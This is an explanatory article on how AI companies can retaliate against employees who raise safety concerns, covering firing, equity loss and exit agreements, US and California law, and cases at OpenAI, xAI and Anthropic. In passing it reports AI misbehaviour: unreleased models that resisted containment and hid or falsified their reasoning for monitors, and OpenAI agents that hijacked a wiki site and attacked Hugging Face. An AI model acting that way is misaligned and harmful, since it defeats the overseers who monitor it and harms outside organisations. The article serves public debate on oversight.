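# Employee retaliation at AI companies: firing, loss of equity, lawsuits and blacklisting, and which to prohibit

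## What retaliation is and why its form matters

Retaliation is when an employer harms a current or former employee because that person raised a concern. The concern may be about fraud, unsafe machinery or, at a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), a model that its makers cannot reliably control. The advocacy group Encode explains in *Whistleblower Protections* that such protections exist so that people can speak up about wrongdoing without fear of retaliation.

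An AI company that wants to punish an employee for giving a warning can fire them, take or freeze their shares, sue them, or blacklist them to hurt their chances of other work. These acts do different kinds of damage, and a rule against one leaves the others available. Anyone drafting a law or company policy therefore has to decide which to prohibit. Under one proposal, companies should at least be barred from suing or blacklisting people who disclose risks, whatever lawmakers decide about firing.

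### What staff can see

AI companies train and test a model for months before anyone outside can use it, and some models are never released. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, both had models far more powerful than those they had released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that these models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Scientists outside the two companies could not have checked any of this because they had no access to the models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

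Accidents are hard to see from outside too. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Asking the company does not always bring out the facts. After OpenAI replied in August 2026 to a letter from US Representative Greg Casar, he and 19 colleagues complained that the reply had left out a warning two employees gave executives months before OpenAI's models attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

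Besides employees, governments have other sources of information, such as safety tests before release, outside audits and compulsory incident reports. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) pointed out that the United States had made few of these mandatory, and argued that often only the people who helped build a model know enough to identify its risks. Outside scrutiny has increased somewhat since then. By October 2026, Nolan notes, California's attorney general had served OpenAI with a subpoena and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also let in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for six days. But even an investigator with a subpoena has to know what to ask for, and an employee is often the person who can tell them.

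### What ties staff to the employer

Employment in the US is *at-will* by default, which means either side may end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The employer does not have to show that the employee did anything wrong. An employee who warns of a danger therefore has no general right to keep the job, and is protected only if a law or contract forbids firing someone for giving that warning.

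Pay strengthens an employee's tie to the company. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 staff, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. Salaries for many roles start above $200,000, so the shares may well matter more than the wage to a typical recruit, although a few very large grants can raise the average a lot. When the job ends, the employee normally loses any *unvested* equity, meaning shares that the company has promised but the employee has not yet earned. Even *vested* equity, which the employee has already earned, may be hard to turn into money, since staff of a private company can usually sell only in a *tender offer*, a sale that the company organises.

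Leaving is expensive even if nobody retaliates. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up his equity when he quit Anthropic after four months to warn the public about AI (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

Finally, contracts tie employees to the company, and two kinds are easy to confuse. A *confidentiality agreement* is a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. A *non-disparagement agreement* is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true facts that are already public. Calling a published safety report sloppy breaks only the non-disparagement agreement, while boasting to a friend about an unreleased model's test scores breaks only the confidentiality agreement.

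Confidential information also covers much more than trade secrets, which are valuable because they are secret and which their owners take reasonable steps to protect. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI employee William Saunders gives the hypothetical example of a company where people say openly among themselves that they do not care whether its systems make fair decisions. An outsider who learned this could not use it to copy any technology, but a broad confidentiality agreement would stop an employee from mentioning it.

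Confidentiality agreements are now a more common obstacle than non-disparagement agreements. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from new contracts after a public controversy over its exit agreements in May 2024, and released former staff from old ones unless the promise was mutual. Anthropic also removed such clauses from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns. Both companies still have good reason to keep their confidentiality agreements.

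### A disclosure, a harmful act and a link between them

Retaliation has three parts: an employee makes a disclosure, in the broad sense of raising a concern with somebody; the employer does something harmful; and the employer does it because of the disclosure. Coxon's loss of equity lacks the second part, since on the published account he resigned and lost the equity as a result. Most disputes, however, are about whether the disclosure caused the harmful act.

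Suppose an engineer at an AI company tests models for dangerous abilities. On 1 March she emails her director to say that the team skipped a security test. On 20 March the company dismisses her by letter, citing "restructuring". If the finance department had already decided in February to close her whole team, this is an ordinary layoff. If the director read the email and then added her to the layoff list, the company has retaliated, and "restructuring" is a *pretext*, a stated reason that hides the real one. The letter, the date and the severance pay could be the same in both cases.

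Real cases tend to fall between these two. Perhaps the engineer had also missed several deadlines, which the director tolerated until the email arrived. One test is whether the company would have dismissed her that month if she had never sent it. If colleagues who missed as many deadlines kept their jobs, it probably would not have. But the company holds the records that would settle the question, such as the drafts of the list and the director's messages.

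OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026, and the two sides disagree about whether the motive was retaliation. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI denies. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) gives the company's account, that an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

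The case also raises a difficulty that the engineer's does not. Her missed deadlines were separate from her email, but when the alleged offence is sharing information, the breach and the warning may be the same act. A company can then truthfully say that it would have fired anyone who passed on those files, and still have fired someone for a disclosure. Asking about motive does not help much here. What matters is whether the employee should have been free to make that disclosure to that recipient.

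The law addresses retaliation by defining *protected disclosures*, reports that a given law or policy shields from retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on what it contains, who receives it and what the reporter believes. Many disclosures meet no such definition, so punishing an employee for one can be retaliation in the ordinary sense and still be lawful.

### Four kinds of disclosure

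An employee with a concern can make an internal report, report to a regulator, criticise the company from public facts, or publish confidential information. The case for protecting the employee is stronger for some of these than for others.

In an *internal report*, no information leaves the company. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, two employees emailed OpenAI executives that the newest models were being tested without proper monitoring. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. The New York Times broke the story in September 2026, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of its article. Protecting employees who report internally does the company very little harm, because it gives up no secret and gets a chance to fix the problem early. OpenAI (2026) promises to protect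 employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy. Under a ban on retaliation, a company could still dismiss people for poor work, including those who had made a complaint.

Internal reports may go to the people whose decisions are at issue. Saunders imagines a company hotline that leads to a single board member, who can tell who is calling and can bury anything embarrassing. Employees still seem to try the internal route first. Three-quarters of the people who have received awards from the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had first raised the matter at work, according to *Call on AI companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The figure is only a rough guide, because it covers people whose tips later succeeded, and they worked in finance, not AI.

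A *report to a regulator* takes confidential information outside the company, but only to a public body that can act on it and does not compete with the company. In a hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold, a routine test shows that a new model, with some manipulation by the user, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. An employee then tells a government agency in confidence. It is far from clear that the company has broken any law, and in mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold doubted that the employee would have had any legal recourse if fired.

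They argue that such a person should be protected because law lags behind new technology, so conduct can be dangerous well before it is illegal. But they approve of limiting protection to serious and specific dangers that the employee reports to the government or inside the company, because too broad a law might let disgruntled staff take technical secrets to competitors. By 2025 the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers, which suggests that regulators find such reports useful even in finance, a field they already watch closely.

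*Criticism from public facts* reveals no secrets. Only the company's reputation is at stake, so its claim to silence people is weak. It might reasonably say that someone who attacks it in public cannot also speak for it, but that argument applies only to a few current jobs, not to people who have left. Saunders considers it a plain abuse to fire an employee over a research paper that criticises the AI industry using only public information.

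Coxon's warning was of this kind. In September 2026 he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress called for action. But a critic who keeps to public facts and opinion cannot produce the evidence behind the worry. One senior House Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Protection for public criticism is easy to grant, but it does not give outsiders access to the test results.

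*Publication of confidential information* can do that, and it is by far the most contested kind. The recipient may be a journalist, the public or a private safety group, and none of them owes the company secrecy unless they have agreed to it. A published weakness may help an attacker, and a trade secret can't be recalled once it is out. Charlie Bullock, who argues for protecting reports to government, said after the OpenAI firings that he knew of no law covering disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He added, as Nolan reports, that this did not make the firings right. The line is awkward to draw in practice because AI companies have begun to invite some of these groups in, so whether talking to one is part of the job or a firing offence can depend on whether the company approved it.

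The argument for protecting employees who go public is that if the board ignores a warning and no regulator is competent to hear it, a rule against publication means the public never learns of the danger. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, therefore asked for protection only after other processes have failed. Saunders, who signed that letter, contrasts an employee who waits out a 30-day deadline for a reply and then tells a reporter as little as necessary with one who ignores a working process and posts a rant that includes the company's intellectual property. The first employee deserves protection on almost any view, provided the danger is real and the disclosure leaves out technical detail, but it is hard to make a case for protecting the second.

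### Four forms and five questions

A company can retaliate for any of these disclosures by firing the person, taking away their equity, suing them or blacklisting them. *Loss of equity* includes cancelling shares, vested or unvested, and quieter measures such as keeping a shareholder out of a tender offer. In a *lawsuit*, the company seeks damages from the person, typically for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing trade secrets. *Blacklisting* means acts by a former employer, alone or with others, that keep a person from getting other work. Companies can also impose milder sanctions, such as a reprimand or a move to a duller project, but the first four have the most influence on whether someone dares to speak.

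Retaliation can silence employees even when it is only threatened. Bullock and Arnold observe that the threat of a suit over a confidentiality agreement may keep a person quiet even if the company would lose in court. Punishing one employee can also discourage others from speaking up. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired argued that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

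Five questions help to compare the forms:

- **How large can the loss be?** The answer depends on the person as well as the act, since a sum that a senior researcher could absorb might ruin a recent graduate.
- **Does the loss have a ceiling?** People who can work out the worst case can save for it, or decide that they are willing to bear it. Without a ceiling they cannot plan at all.
- **Can it reach someone who has already left?** Former employees often know nearly as much as current ones. If resignation put them beyond the company's reach, they would be the natural people to speak.
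- **Can outsiders see it?** Journalists, courts and future recruits can respond only to acts they know about. Even a visible act may have a hidden motive, so this is a separate matter from proving the causal link.
- **Can a court, or the company itself, undo it?** Some losses a judge can reverse with an order or a payment. Others last longer than the case, and for those a ban has to work in advance, by deterring the company.

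## Firing

A dismissed employee loses a salary, health insurance and any unvested shares. Someone in the US on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers, may also lose the right to stay, because they normally have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. These losses are serious, but an employee can estimate them beforehand. Suppose the engineer who emailed her director about the skipped security test earns $300,000 a year and would need six months to find similar work. Being fired would cost her about $150,000 in wages, plus the unvested shares. She may decide she can bear that loss and save for it before sending the email.

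Firing also works only against current employees. Anthropic could not fire Jacob Coxon, who quit to give his warning. Worried staff therefore have a reason to quit before speaking out. But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months, as the company trains new models, and she can no longer check whether anyone fixed the problem she saw.

Outsiders usually learn that a firing has happened. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal of OpenAI's three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, within days. But a company can also make the job unbearable until the person resigns, which looks to outsiders like an ordinary departure. California courts treat such a resignation as a dismissal if any reasonable person would have quit. Outsiders seldom learn the motive for a firing, and most of the law on retaliatory firing is about how to establish it.

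### Proving the motive

US courts have traditionally decided retaliation claims in three steps, which the Supreme Court set out for discrimination cases in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The employee must first show that she made a protected report, that the employer then did something harmful to her (an "adverse action"), and that the two are linked. At this stage, closeness in time is often enough to show the link. The employer must then give a lawful reason for the action, with some evidence. Finally, the employee must prove that this reason is a pretext.

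The engineer would get past the first stage of her case if the law protects her email, because the company dismissed her 19 days later. The company would then say it dismissed her as part of a restructuring. She would look for evidence against this, such as drafts of the layoff list without her name, a good performance review from February, or proof that colleagues with the same job stayed. It would also help her if the company's reason changed between the dismissal letter and the hearing. She can generally demand the company's documents only after suing, so she has to decide whether to sue without knowing what they contain.

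This order suits cases where the employer has one real reason and one false one, but it works badly when both are real. If the engineer had missed deadlines, she will struggle to show that this reason is a pretext, even if the employer would not have fired her for that alone.

Some whistleblower laws therefore use a *contributing-factor test*. The employee only has to show that her report was probably one of the reasons for the dismissal. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, which means showing that this is highly probable, a stricter standard than the usual one in civil cases. California applies this test to whistleblowers under section 1102.6 of its Labor Code, which requires the employer to have had "legitimate, independent reasons". SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI developers, applies the same test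 to the safety staff it covers.

The leading California case is *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who worked for the paint manufacturer PPG, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint in colours nobody had ordered, so that PPG would not have to buy it back from the shop. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later fired him, citing poor sales. A federal judge applied the traditional order of proof and ruled against Lawson because he had not shown that the sales figures were a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he did not need to show this. An employee can win even if the stated reason is genuine, provided the report also contributed to the firing and the employer cannot prove that it would have fired the employee anyway.

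The US Supreme Court read the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal law that protects financial whistleblowers, in a similar way in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). The bank UBS fired Trevor Murray, a research strategist, in 2012, soon after he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew his reports. The Court held unanimously that he did not have to prove that UBS intended to retaliate, only that his complaint contributed to the decision to fire him. In 2025 an appeals court threw out his jury award of about $900,000 for the second time, because the trial judge had told jurors that the complaint counted as a contributing factor if it merely tended to affect the decision.

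Employers can meet the stricter standard. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a California appeal court rejected an employee's claim because the county had strong evidence that it let her go for insubordination and dishonesty.

California also makes it easier for employees to prove the link between a protected act and a punishment. Since January 2024, section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers whistleblowing and other protected conduct, has contained a *rebuttable presumption* in favour of an employee whom the employer punishes within 90 days of the protected act. The engineer, dismissed after 19 days, would not need an incriminating message to start her case. The company could rebut the presumption, for example with dated records showing that the finance department had decided in February to close her team. An employer could also avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91,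 although the employee could still argue the link in the ordinary way.

All these rules apply only to protected reports, so a person can prove the motive perfectly and still lose.

### Kim, Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister

Devin Kim's lawsuit against Elon Musk's AI company xAI shows how a plaintiff has to fit a safety concern to the law. Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its first hires that year and soon reached a leading position. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes the suit, which he filed in a California court on 9 June 2026. Kim claims that he tried to put safeguards on the company's chatbot, Grok, and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, refused them, even though Musk expected proper safety testing. He says Ba then abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to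 the company's leaders on AI safety. Neither xAI nor its parent, SpaceX, immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, so the report gives only Kim's allegations, which the other side had yet to contest.

California's general whistleblower law protects reports of law-breaking, so Kim says he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A judge may find such a broad prediction less persuasive than a report of a specific violation. The timing is more promising for him, because the presumption applies if he made a protected complaint in the 90 days before he was fired. California also forbids an employer to punish an employee because it believes that he *may* disclose a violation, which could cover a presentation Kim had not yet given.

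The evidence linking Leopold Aschenbrenner's firing to his warnings is unusually direct, if his account is accurate. He worked at OpenAI on the superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems more capable than people. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the account he gave on a podcast in June 2024. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's models and methods were poorly protected against spies, especially Chinese ones. After a serious security incident he sent the memo to the board, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for it. Investigators later went through his communications and asked about his loyalty to the company.

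OpenAI then fired him for leaking. Six months earlier he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. He says he had removed the confidential parts, and that the company could point only to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028, a goal his team had already made public. According to him, OpenAI also complained that he had discussed AI policy with outsiders, and that he had been unforthcoming with investigators because he could not remember whom he had sent the document to. He says several dozen former colleagues confirmed that discussing AI policy with outsiders was normal there.

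He says the company also told him that he would only have received a warning if not for the security memo. Under the contributing-factor test, that remark would be nearly decisive, because OpenAI could hardly prove that it would have fired him over the document alone. Under the traditional test, he would still have to show that the leak was a false reason. thezvi, an open critic of OpenAI, concludes that if the account is true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext. But the remark is his own recollection of a private conversation. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. The law also might not have protected his memo, because weak security is not necessarily illegal, even though the board was a suitable recipient.

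OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to the risky launch of an "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee on grounds of sex, and that her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised. She denies discriminating.

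Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to strengthen the law, write that almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation. That is probably right, but it is just as hard for outsiders to prove that it wasn't. The evidence is in a personnel file, which a company has decent reasons to keep private to protect the other employee. A court would ask whether the allegation reached OpenAI before or after she objected to the launch, who investigated it, and how the company had treated other managers with similar findings against them. The gap of a few weeks looks suspicious and may well fall within California's 90 days, but alone it is weak evidence of what happened, because a person can object to a product and mistreat a colleague in the same month.

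### The dismissals of October 2026

More is public about the firing of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang than about any of these cases, but OpenAI has still not said exactly what they did. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first said, on 1 October, that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bloomberg, cited by Nolan, reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

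On 9 October OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "significant breach of trust" and said the decision to fire them was not about safety concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) collects the company's other statements. A research leader praised the three in an internal memo and wrote: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. When the news site TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken, OpenAI did not answer directly.

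Korbak, Wang and Balesni had set out their side the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny leaking a September story in The Information about supposed new OpenAI designs that would make its models harder to monitor, and point out that the story damaged their efforts to get companies to agree limits on such designs. They also mention rumours about a board-level memo that somebody had shared, and say nobody at OpenAI ever put this allegation to them.

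Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, in conversation but never in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job." The head of safety said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Wang says that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't do so. The executive's messages kept arriving in the same inbox as her own, with nothing to tell them apart. She accidentally opened a sensitive message, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

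Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to the people who monitor them. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI fired the three as punishment for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

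Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The company fired three people, while 394 of its employees signed a petition for companies to pace their work on the most advanced AI. Its statements grew broader over nine days, but they all concern the handling of sensitive information, and an invented reason is more likely to change altogether. But all three had called for pacing or raised safety concerns on social media in September, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". If the company wanted to frighten the rest, firing three well-known people would be enough.

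A lawsuit might never reach these arguments. Charlie Bullock, quoted by Nolan, says California law protects whistleblowers from being fired only when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company. If the only disclosure was to METR, the claim fails whatever OpenAI's motive. The three would have a better chance if they could show that they had made a protected report internally and that it contributed to their firing. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them over the information alone.

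Constantin reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the dispute at the end of October. They asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on models in place until there is independent oversight. The letter puts pressure on OpenAI but does not compel it to open its files.

### Trust as a reason to dismiss

An AI company needs to be able to remove people it no longer trusts. A safety researcher may have access to unreleased models, the methods used to train them and test results that show how to misuse them. If the researcher passes these on, the company cannot get them back, so it has to act on suspicion, well before it could prove its case in court.

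Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a related argument in 2024 against the open letter on a right to warn, in remarks that thezvi reproduces. Achiam wrote that disclosing confidential information from a leading AI company can be outright dangerous, even with good intentions. He added that company leaders had long allowed, and even supported, staff worrying about catastrophe in public, on the single condition that nobody broke trust by sharing secrets. If so, protecting leakers could leave safety staff worse off, because companies would tell them less and they would notice fewer dangers. thezvi doubts that there was ever only one condition. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI reprimanded him for writing to its own board, which suggests there was a second.

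All this is a good argument for cutting off access immediately, but a weaker one for immediate dismissal. A company can disable an employee's badge and passwords in an afternoon and keep paying them for a few weeks while someone outside the management chain investigates. The company might reply that a safety researcher without access has nothing to do, and that it cannot keep people in limbo for years. That is fair, but a few weeks would be long enough to put every allegation to the employee and hear their answer.

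Lost trust is also too vague to settle whether a firing was retaliation. A manager will stop trusting a researcher who copied model files to a private laptop, and may also stop trusting one who told an outside investigator something embarrassing and true. The manager may be sincere in both cases, but has a reason to dismiss only the first researcher. Firing the second would be retaliation, so a court or board has to ask what destroyed the trust.

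OpenAI had given Korbak the job of contact with METR, so it must have objected to how he did that job rather than to the contact itself. Perhaps he handed over material that the company had not cleared, or used a channel that it could not check. If the rule was clear and the material sensitive, OpenAI had grounds to remove him. Or perhaps he answered METR's questions more frankly than executives liked, in which case the company punished him for doing his job well.

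OpenAI says the policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues say the investigation was unprecedented and the company was still developing its policies. Both could be true if OpenAI had clear general rules on confidential information but had not decided how they applied to METR. In that case, the fair response would have been to correct him and write the rule down. The instructions he was given and his messages to METR should show which account is right. METR presumably has copies of the messages, so they could be checked without relying on OpenAI, though METR may have promised to keep them confidential.

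Firing an investigator's main contact, unlike firing a careless engineer, also makes outside evaluation harder, because evaluators rely on insiders to explain what the records mean and where to look. OpenAI's next contact will know what happened to Korbak and may well refer every awkward question to the lawyers. OpenAI could limit this damage by stating what he did wrong. The three have asked it to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups.

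Although Wang's case looks better for the employer at first, since no company wants its staff reading an executive's mail, her account is easy to check. The requests to IT should have dates, the mail system probably recorded what she opened, and the executive should still have her message. If those records support her account, a mistake she reported within minutes is poor evidence that she could not be trusted. If they show that she opened one message after another, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to fire her, whatever her views on safety. OpenAI could have someone independent check the records without publishing the emails.

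### What a court can restore

A court that finds for a fired employee can order the company to take her back (*reinstatement*) or to pay her. *Back pay* covers the wages she lost between the dismissal and the judgment, less what she earned, or could reasonably have earned, in that time. Suppose the engineer is out of work for six months, then takes a job at $240,000 a year, and wins her case two years after the dismissal. She would have earned $600,000 in her old job and has earned $360,000 in the new one, so her back pay is $240,000. The court may add damages for distress, and *front pay* for future losses if she cannot return to her old job. In California she may also receive a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

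The deduction for new earnings matters in AI because skilled people are in demand. The more a fired employee earns afterwards, the less the old employer owes in wages. Days before Kim sued, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced that he had become its president. The deduction is reasonable if the aim is to compensate the employee, but the remaining bill does little to deter a rich company. A bill for $240,000 would hardly affect OpenAI, since it is a fraction of what the company paid its average employee in shares in 2025.

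Employees who keep confidential files can lose part of what they would otherwise recover for an unlawful firing. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age-discrimination case, a newspaper learned only after firing a secretary that she had copied some of its financial documents. The US Supreme Court let her claim proceed. But it held that if an employer can show it would have fired someone for such misconduct alone, it should not normally have to reinstate her or give her front pay. In that case, back pay should also generally stop on the day the employer found out. A safety researcher who takes home copies of test results as proof runs the same risk, unless a whistleblower law protects the copying.

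Reinstatement is the only remedy that puts the employee back where she can see the danger, but it works poorly at an AI company. Judges are already reluctant to order it when the two sides have become hostile, which is partly why front pay exists. A safety researcher's work depends on access to secret systems and on colleagues who speak openly. A court can order the company to restore her title and salary, but it can hardly make executives include her in sensitive discussions or supervise which models she is allowed to test. Delay makes this worse, because even if she wins in two years, the company will have replaced the models she knew and perhaps disbanded her team.

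In California, section 1102.62 of the Labor Code lets a judge grant a whistleblower temporary relief before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other employees, which is the harm that the three OpenAI researchers describe in their letter. The US Labor Department, which handles complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, has a compromise called *economic reinstatement* for cases where a return to the workplace would be a problem. The employer resumes paying the employee but does not have to let her back in. At an AI company, this would protect her income and the company's secrets, but she could no longer see what was happening to the models she had warned about.

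## Loss of equity

A company can hurt an employee through her shares in four ways, some of which can affect her years after she leaves.

In *forfeiture*, an employee's unvested shares go back to the company when her job ends. In *cancellation*, the company takes back vested shares. In *exclusion from tender offers*, the employee keeps her vested shares but the company bars her from the sales it organises, so she may have no way to sell them. In a *conditional payment*, the company gives a departing employee money or shares only if she signs an agreement, which may include a promise not to criticise the company.

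Almost any dismissal, whatever the reason, causes an employee to forfeit her unvested shares, which are pay for future work she will no longer do. The company makes no separate decision about them, so she can usually complain only about the firing. Canceling vested shares does take a separate decision, and it removes pay for work she has already done, much like demanding that she return last year's salary.

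A company that lets an employee keep her vested equity only if she stays silent is threatening to cancel it, because she would lose something she already had by refusing. Offering her three months' salary for her silence can be harmless, because if she refuses, she is no worse off than if nobody had made the offer.

| | Forfeiture of unvested shares | Cancellation of vested shares | Exclusion from tender offers | Conditional payment |
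|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How large can the loss be?** | Several years of expected pay in shares | Everything the employee has earned in shares | The use of the money, and most of the shares' value if the price later collapses | The sum on offer |
| **Does the loss have a ceiling?** | Yes, the value of the unvested grant | Yes, the value of the stake | Yes, the value of the stake | Yes, and she knows it in advance |
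| **Can it reach someone who has left?** | No, it happens once, on leaving | Yes, for as long as she holds the shares | Yes, at every sale | The offer comes on leaving, but the promise may last for life |
| **Can outsiders see it?** | They see only the departure | Not unless she tells them | Hardly, and she may not learn the reason herself | Not if the agreement is secret |
| **Can a court or the company undo it?** | A court can add the shares' value to the damages for an unlawful firing | Either can restore the shares | The company can admit her to the next sale, at the price of that day | The company can release her from the promise |

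### Vesting and the cliff

Companies usually spread a grant of shares over several years, and some of it vests every month or quarter. Many also set a *cliff*, a minimum period of work before any of it vests. Suppose the engineer who reported the skipped security test has a grant of $2.4 million over four years, or $50,000 a month, with a 12-month cliff. The company chooses when to dismiss her. If it does so after 11 months, she gets none of the grant, but after 13 months she would keep $650,000 and lose the other $1.75 million.

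The industry standard for a vesting cliff is 12 months, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would eliminate it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before their first shares vested. OpenAI was competing for recruits and probably meant to encourage bold research rather than whistleblowing, but the change protects both. Without a cliff, the engineer would keep $550,000 after 11 months. xAI reportedly made a similar change in the summer of 2025. Anthropic still had a six-month cliff when Jacob Coxon resigned two months before reaching it, he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

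A cliff also gives the company something to bargain with. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner just before his cliff, when he had close to $1 million in unvested equity, and offered him that equity if he signed the exit documents. He refused. As thezvi concedes, OpenAI was at least offering him something he did not already own. The timing is weak evidence of a plan, though thezvi doubts that it was a coincidence. Many companies review new staff shortly before their first shares vest, because dismissing a disappointing employee costs more afterward.

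Forfeiture can be a large loss even long after the vesting cliff if the share price has risen. A dismissed engineer can expect a new grant from her next employer, which will replace much of the old one if share prices have not changed. But if her old company's shares have tripled since she joined, the unvested $1.75 million is now worth $5.25 million, and a rival's offer of another $2.4 million over four years would replace less than half of it. At a fast-growing AI company, a dismissed employee can easily lose more in unvested shares than in wages.

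### What OpenAI's leavers had to sign

The best-documented threat to vested equity was in OpenAI's exit paperwork. Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), published by the news site Vox in May 2024, revealed the threat, and a second Vox article reproduced the main documents five days later. At the time, OpenAI paid much of its staff's compensation in *units*, share-like claims on its future profits. Investors valued the company at about $80 billion, which made many early employees' units worth millions.

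The condition began with one line in the paperwork that people signed on joining, which required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units. Few recruits gave it much thought. A general release is a common document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, and the term doesn't suggest a lifelong ban on criticism.

Departing employees received the agreement and a letter repeating the 60-day condition for vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week, but an OpenAI representative insisted on the deadline. When another asked for two weeks, a representative wrote that not signing "could impact your equity". Seven days is very little time for a decision about millions of dollars. It normally includes five working days, the minimum California has set since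 2022 for departing employees to consult a lawyer about such an agreement. Federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider giving up an age-discrimination claim.

The agreement contained a non-disparagement promise with no end date and a secrecy clause that prohibited even admitting the agreement existed. All OpenAI offered in return was to let the employee keep her vested equity, which she could still lose if she later broke the terms. The secrecy clause also kept departing employees from discussing the terms with each other and recruits from learning about them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the provision dated from 2019. According to an estimate in AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, more than 500 people may have signed.

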